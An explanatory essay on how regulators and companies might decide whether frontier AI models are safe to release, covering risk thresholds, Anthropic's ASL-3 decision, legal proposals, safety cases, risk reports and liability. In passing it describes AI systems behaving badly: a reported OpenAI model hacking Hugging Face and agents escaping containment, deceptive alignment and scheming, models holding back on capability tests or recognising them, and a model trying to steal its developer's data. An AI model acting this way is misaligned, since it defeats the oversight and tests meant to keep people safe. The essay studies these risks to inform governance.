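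In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies set risk thresholds but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide a release directly. A company might decide, for instance, to accept a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a certain disaster, then ask what a model would have to be able to do to push the risk above that level. This makes the reasoning behind a capability threshold visible, but the company still needs an unreliable risk estimate to derive the capability threshold from the risk threshold.

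Others have asked experts for the missing numbers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a difficult test. With screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on the models, it fell to 0.4%. These estimates help a government compare policies, but checking even the highest by observation would take 200 years without an epidemic. Most of the specialists were also wrong about a forecast that could be checked sooner. They expected models to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by the time the study appeared.

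SaferAI, a French non-profit, breaks the question into smaller ones. In December 2025, it published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts, and language models that imitated experts, estimated how a given score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. Repeated simulations then combined these estimates into a range of outcomes. Specialists can debate one step at a time, and they can use data to correct the estimates for some steps, such as the number of attacks. But errors multiply, so if experts overestimate each of four factors threefold, the result is 81 times too high. The method also covers only the attacks its designers thought of, so it cannot put an upper limit on the total risk.

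### *Bounding the Black Box*

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators require an actual failure rate, in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer must then show by sampling that the system stays below that limit. This would separate the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical work of testing, and the authority would have to state that decision openly. A third party could repeat the test without access to the model's weights.

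Suppose a car's emergency braking system uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. For each photograph, the test creates many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy and checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they do, the curve gives the probability that an alteration would make the network choose a wrong answer. The test averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error.

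The test gave good results on small networks. For the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had studied, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact calculation took hours. But Levy and Perl set the limit for the emergency brake at one failure in a billion, and the test cannot practically establish that. Their margin for error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. To shrink the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence, a developer would need

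$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18} \text{ photographs}$$

At a million photographs a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The ordinary rule for failure-free testing would need only 4.6 billion independent trials. The bell curve is also a weak basis for estimating such a small probability, because one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of typical size contains no data. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one.

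They took the one-in-a-billion figure from aviation, which they cite as evidence that regulators can verify such thresholds for complex systems. But aviation regulators do not apply the figure to software.

The method has further problems with language models. When testers replaced single letters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close. In one case the estimate was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1,700 in a million, far too large for rare failures. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and call governing general-purpose models an open problem.

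Their method could therefore bound how often ordinary noise changes a narrow system's output, if a rate of perhaps one in 100 is good enough, but it cannot bound the chance that a frontier model helps an attacker or causes a catastrophe. The first stage may be more useful than the second, since a regulator could publish the level of risk it accepts even if nobody can yet measure whether a model exceeds that level.

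### Anthropic's "cannot rule out" decision

In May 2025, Anthropic's tests could neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous capability in one of its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below this threshold, it had to apply the safeguards anyway.

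In one test, volunteers planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five or more would be clearly dangerous. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

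Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for every earlier model, but concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4, and released the model with the stricter safeguards on 22 May. These included filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security measures to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic had set this consequence for missing evidence before it knew the result. On 14 May, however, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to leave out attacks by sophisticated insiders. This may have been a reasonable correction, but Anthropic made it eight days before the standard first applied.

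The rule worked because the safeguards were ready. A company that could not rule out a more dangerous capability, and had no adequate safeguards for it, would have had to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general commitment to pause in that situation. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a plan for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. *Time* magazine reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

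Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in the lead. It also argued that the evidence of risk was inconclusive. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it helped run to settle the question still gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

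## Exclusion, waivers or substitute evidence for frontier AI: the arguments

Anthropic could show neither that its newest models were safe nor that they were dangerous. In such a case, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. It can be released if a regulator must prove danger, but not if developers must prove safety. Exclusion puts the burden on developers. A waiver lets them proceed without meeting it, and substitute evidence gives them another way to meet it.

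### Exclusion until the developer proves safety

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, is a leading advocate of exclusion. He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of harm. According to the news site Ainauten's summary of his June 2026 *Guardian* column, he called for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build or release frontier systems, like those required for nuclear plants and aircraft.

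Russell derives his limit from nuclear power. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Among company leaders, Sundar Pichai of Google has put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 10%, Elon Musk at 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 25%. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

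The calculation is rough, because Russell's limits are yearly and the leaders' estimates cover no stated period. If Amodei's 25% risk is spread evenly over 25 years, it is about 1.1% a year, which is over a million times Russell's more lenient limit. The estimates are also opinions, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. But Amodei's figure would have to be about a million times too high for the true risk to meet that limit, so these weaknesses hardly affect the conclusion for anyone who takes the estimates seriously.

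The nuclear industry has not achieved the figure of one in ten million, though engineers might calculate it for a new design. At least five commercial reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one in 4,000 per reactor-year, while the NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Russell said at a United Nations meeting in 2024 that Chernobyl had happened despite all the industry's efforts and had wiped out the global nuclear industry. If he is right, AI developers also have a commercial reason to want strict rules.

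Others have called for a halt. In March 2023, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In October 2025, Russell and about 800 others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and the public supported it. Meeting this condition would not require a failure rate, but someone would have to decide when scientists agreed.

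On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits took the argument to court. They want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems, and relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

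The lawsuit seeks an exclusion, but the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. Under California's law, they must show that a practice is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and that they lost money or property because of it. The leaders' statements help the plaintiffs, who can quote the companies' estimates of the risk instead of measuring it. But an estimate that AI in general may go badly does not show how dangerous any one company's next model is.

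### Objections to exclusion

**Lost benefits.** A ban on new models would leave existing ones in use but delay the benefits of new ones. If better AI would save a million lives a year through medical research, each year of delay would mean a million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000.

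Supporters of a halt think the reduction would be much larger. However, the same arithmetic counts against a limit as strict as Russell's. A model with a one in ten million yearly chance of causing extinction would cause 800 deaths a year on average, and Russell's rule would bar it even if it saved a million lives. He could answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations, and that the people at risk never agreed to the risk. The dispute is then partly about how much weight future people deserve, which safety tests cannot settle.

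**Rival developers.** If careful companies stop, careless ones may take the lead. According to Swenson, President Trump supports rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. This argument works only if going ahead actually stops the rival. Imagine that a careful company's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful company takes the rival's place, the risk falls from 10% to 5%. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, it rises to

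$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 14.5\%$$

A national law would solve the problem among American companies but not between countries. Some company leaders have said they support slowing down, which suggests they might accept a rule that also bound their competitors.

**Harm before release.** Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes how an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. A complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their protected environments and that the company did not notice for days. A rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would take effect too late to prevent such an incident.

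Russell's proposal covers this case, because a company would need a licence before it built the system. But the regulator would have no model to test at that stage, so it would have to accept evidence about how carefully the company works, such as its security, monitoring and containment plans. If an exclusion begins early enough to prevent such harm, the regulator therefore also needs substitute evidence to decide who gets a licence.

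**An impossible standard.** Companies can object that nobody knows how to show that a model meets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. By the 3/*p* rule, confirming a risk of one in 100 million a year by observation would take 300 million years. Russell replies that nobody would accept this excuse from a nuclear plant operator. He is right that a developer's inability to measure a risk does not make the risk acceptable. But nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and even they have to rely on judgement for software.

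Without an accepted method of calculation, Russell's limit would amount to a ban of unknown length. A government may have good reasons for such a ban, but should present it as a ban, as the October 2025 letter did. Otherwise, companies might spend years trying to meet a standard that no assessor knows how to apply.

### Exclusion from particular uses

A narrower exclusion bars models only from specific uses. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Regulators could also keep language models out of reactor shutdown systems, where simpler equipment already works well. Such rules give up few benefits, and regulators can impose them without estimating a model's overall risk.

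They work best when a known operator controls the equipment and an inspector can check it. They do little about a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, or about an agent that escapes from its developer.

The lawsuit also challenges recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A ban on this activity alone could apply inside a company, before any model is released. The activity is hard to define, because programmers already use AI for ordinary coding, and a tool that speeds up all programming also speeds up AI research. A rule might instead bar systems from starting training runs or changing their own safeguards without human approval. Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule more easily, though people might approve each step without understanding it.

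### Waivers under other names

Few people openly argue that developers should waive their own safety requirements, but some company policies have much the same effect. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the reduction, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company also promised to remain more protective than the competitor. This is close to a waiver with conditions written in advance, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

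A company can also change the requirement, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the new safeguards but complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that the company had "quietly weakened" the standard. A waiver would have left the stricter standard in force and recorded that Anthropic had not met it, whereas the change left no shortfall to record. Anthropic's 2026 policy needs fewer waivers because it dropped the general commitment to pause.

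Waivers are defensible because companies write their rules before they have seen the models, so some rules will turn out to be wrong. A company that can never make an exception has a reason to write weak rules, or to rewrite them when they become inconvenient. An exception can also improve safety, for example if a new model fixes a dangerous fault in the current one but lacks one planned safeguard. A signed and published waiver would let outsiders see what was missing and who accepted the risk.

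Waivers are a weak safeguard if a company's own leaders approve them, because those leaders profit from the release while people outside the company bear most of the risk. NASA's waivers failed even though the agency had no competitor waiting to launch first. An outside body could grant waivers instead, but it would need enough information to refuse one and no stake in the release date.

### Permission unless a regulator proves danger

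In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control.

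Independent evaluators would examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

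Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a court procedure in which the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

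The omission could matter in a close case. If a delay would cost $100 million and release carries a 5% chance of $10 billion in damage, the average loss from release is $500 million, so blocking the model is clearly the better choice. The Commerce Department would tell the judge about the danger anyway, but the $100 million is the only one of these losses that the law would explicitly require the judge to weigh.

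A serious argument for making the government go to court is that an official who could block any model might favour one company, punish another for its politics, or block useful products out of excessive caution. A judge who examines the evidence independently gives a company some protection against this. Hashim, who opposes the draft, attributes it partly to Anthropic's experience as the target of what he calls a capricious executive branch.

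But the draft bill handles missing evidence badly. If Anthropic, with full access to Claude Opus 4, could not settle whether the model was dangerous, the Commerce Department could hardly have proved an imminent danger in court. Anthropic added safeguards because of this uncertainty, but under the bill it would have prevented the government from blocking the model.

Critics also worry about the evaluators, who would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without ever allowing the Commerce Department to set federal standards for evaluators or models. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, says a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim does think the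 draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to change the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino also said the draft turned proposals Anthropic had already published into bill text and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

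A compromise would let the regulator block a model temporarily on incomplete evidence and give the company a prompt hearing before a judge. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures without first winning a court case, but aircraft makers can still challenge such orders.

### How a frontier safety case works

In 1965, the British nuclear industry introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that regulators later required at Sizewell B. Researchers proposed them for frontier AI in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) describes sixteen arguments and rates each on how soon developers could use it, how convincing it could be, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three. The highest-rated arguments included those based on monitoring and on having the model reason in text that people can read.

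Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched a safety case for an imaginary model. Reviewers would assume the model was unsafe until the developer convinced them otherwise. The developer claims that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It supports this with an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. The table sets out the argument in four steps, with a remaining doubt about each.

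| What the developer argues | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It has found every route by which the model could cause such an event | A risk report that outsiders have checked | Everyone may have missed the same route |
| A model below certain capability limits could not cause enough harm | Consultation with experts | The experts may have set a limit too high |
| The model is below every limit | Capability tests and attempts by outsiders to exceed the limits | The model may have held back, or the testers may have used it badly |
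| It will stay below them while in use | A forecast of improvements, with a safety buffer | New tools may improve the model faster than expected |

The buffer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed it, the developer must write a new safety case. The case also lists the conditions it assumes, such as access through the developer's servers and an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff. If the developer later published the model's weights, the case would no longer apply.

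Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the numerical claim is its weakest part. If reviewers are 99% confident in each of the four steps, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 4%. Assume that the yearly risk would then be one in 10,000. The overall risk is up to

$$0.04 \times 10^{-4} = 4 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year}$$

which is 40 times the limit, even if the risk is zero when all four steps are right. To meet the limit, the total doubt would have to be below one in 1,000. More tests would not help if the doubt concerned a route that nobody had considered. The safety case is still useful, because it tells a reviewer which assumptions matter most, but it supports a much weaker claim than one in ten million.

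### Evidence from the whole life of a model

The developer in this example tests a finished model and argues that it can be released. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider that far too late to begin a safety case. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues find that most frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. They also criticise one template for supporting a claim about cyberattacks with test results alone, without an argument for why the results are enough.

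They sketch an alternative for two hazards. One is that the model may help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim. The developer reduces each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, it might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. A named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The developer also keeps a hazard log, which lists known dangers and who must deal with each.

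This would give a reviewer much more to examine, but the risk owner still wouldn't know how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest applying the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They note that existential catastrophe would count as an infinite harm, and think ALARP eases that problem. It seems to make it worse, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing an infinite harm.

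Even a finite value implies enormous spending. British officials value preventing one death at about £2 million. At that rate, reducing the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million is worth £16 billion, and the "grossly disproportionate" test would require the developer to spend more than that. If the developer's estimate of the reduction were ten times too high or too low, the required spending would be wrong by the same factor. ALARP can still help with cheap precautions, since a developer could not justify leaving out a £10 million safeguard that might plausibly achieve such a reduction.

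In 2025, Habli and six colleagues proposed a broader structure, the University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. "Balanced" means that the safety case also covers issues such as privacy and fairness, and their conflicts with safety. "Integrated" means that it connects the technical evidence to the social and ethical claims it supports. "Grounded" means that it uses established safety practice, including considering where and how people will use the system. For a hospital chatbot, the case would link tests of the model to the nurses' work and to any patients the chatbot served less well.

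This helps prevent a developer from treating a good test score as proof that the hospital is safe. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model with millions of users, because the developer cannot describe every setting in detail. A wider argument also gives reviewers more to check, which could distract them from an unlikely catastrophe.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why these older methods need changes. Engineers specify what an aircraft system should do before building it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A customer's safety case can also become outdated when the supplier changes the model without notice. When nobody can agree on the correct output, developers often argue that a system is no worse than what people already use.

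Such comparisons are practical, but small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, and reviewers treat that as no real change, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. NASA made a similar mistake when it compared new O-ring damage with damage it had already accepted. Comparing every new model with the same baseline would reveal the trend.

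### Criticisms of safety cases, and replies

Greenblatt thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that researchers who set out to show a model is safe will look less hard for evidence of danger. He also expects the company to want a flattering document, and doubts it would stop if it couldn't produce a good safety case. He prefers a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including security incidents, broken commitments and employees' views.

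In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved, and the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should collect evidence about risks throughout development, much as Greenblatt wants. A reader of Greenblatt's article doubted that a different title would make researchers more candid. Both replies have some force, but knowing the proper method does not guarantee that people will follow it, since the Nimrod team failed to do so in an industry with long experience of safety cases.

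Others object that risk reports give up too much. If a company only has to list evidence, it may conclude that nobody has proved the model dangerous and go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where outsiders could criticise it. That seems better, provided that someone other than the company has the power to act on the criticism.

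Another criticism is that developers judge their own work. Their knowledge is needed because they know their models best, but they lose money if they decide against release. Greenblatt suggests that independent experts with the same access as employees should ideally write the risk report, and that outsiders should also check what the company removes before publication. He accepts that staff might share less with each other if they knew an outsider would report it. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, but it still decides whether to release its models.

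Evidence about a model's aims raises a harder problem. Once a model is capable enough to cause great harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to do so, and must argue instead that the safeguards will work or that the model will not try. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% of cases in tests. This result is encouraging, but the model may just have learned to recognise the tests.

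One reply is to make a safety case that doesn't rely on the model's aims. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and four colleagues sketched one that assumes a model may try to steal data from its developer. Testers train a copy of the model to attempt the theft, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. If the copy fails, the original should fail too, whatever its aims. But the argument depends on the copy trying as hard and as cleverly as the original could, which becomes harder to show as models become more capable than the testers.

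Finally, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general are effective, although most practitioners consider them useful. The critics they cite, including Wassyng, who took part in the Darlington inspection, warn that safety cases are very difficult to write and review well, so weak ones can give false assurance.

### Combining safeguards, review and liability

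Several proposals combine these approaches so that the safety case doesn't depend on a single argument. A regulator could apply a claim limit to each safeguard. A developer might say that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, its filter catches 99% of the rest, and its staff stop 99% of what remains. Together, these figures imply that one attempt in a million succeeds. If the regulator credited each safeguard with stopping no more than 90%, the figure would be one in 1,000. Even that figure assumes the safeguards fail independently, and an attacker may find one trick that defeats both the model and the filter. Because attackers can try repeatedly, the limit should apply to how often a determined attacker succeeds, not how often a single request does.

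Independent review could deal with some of the conflicts of interest, but much depends on who pays the reviewers. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, a central fund paid auditors a fixed rate, officials assigned them at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI evaluations involve more judgement than pollution readings, so rechecking them would be harder, but Congress could still stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

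A staged release could begin with a few vetted users and expand if nothing went wrong. It would reveal common failures while the company could still withdraw the model, and it would give security teams time to fix weaknesses the model had found. It would provide much less evidence about rare catastrophes, and a dangerous model could do serious harm at the first stage. A company that publishes a model's weights also can't withdraw the model later, because anyone can keep a copy.

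Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, which encourages care without requiring a regulator to know the risk in advance. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, a tenth of the harm. After an extinction nobody could sue, which is one reason Russell wants approval before release instead of fines afterwards.

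Compulsory insurance would make the company pay part of the cost before release, through its premium. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the safety case, because its own money would be at stake. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes Anthropic's warning, in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

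American nuclear operators face a similar limit. Under a 1957 law, they buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. It would not cover the worst cases, and insurers would have little data to set prices. But if they refused to cover a model at any price its developer could afford, regulators would have a reason to examine it more closely before allowing its release.
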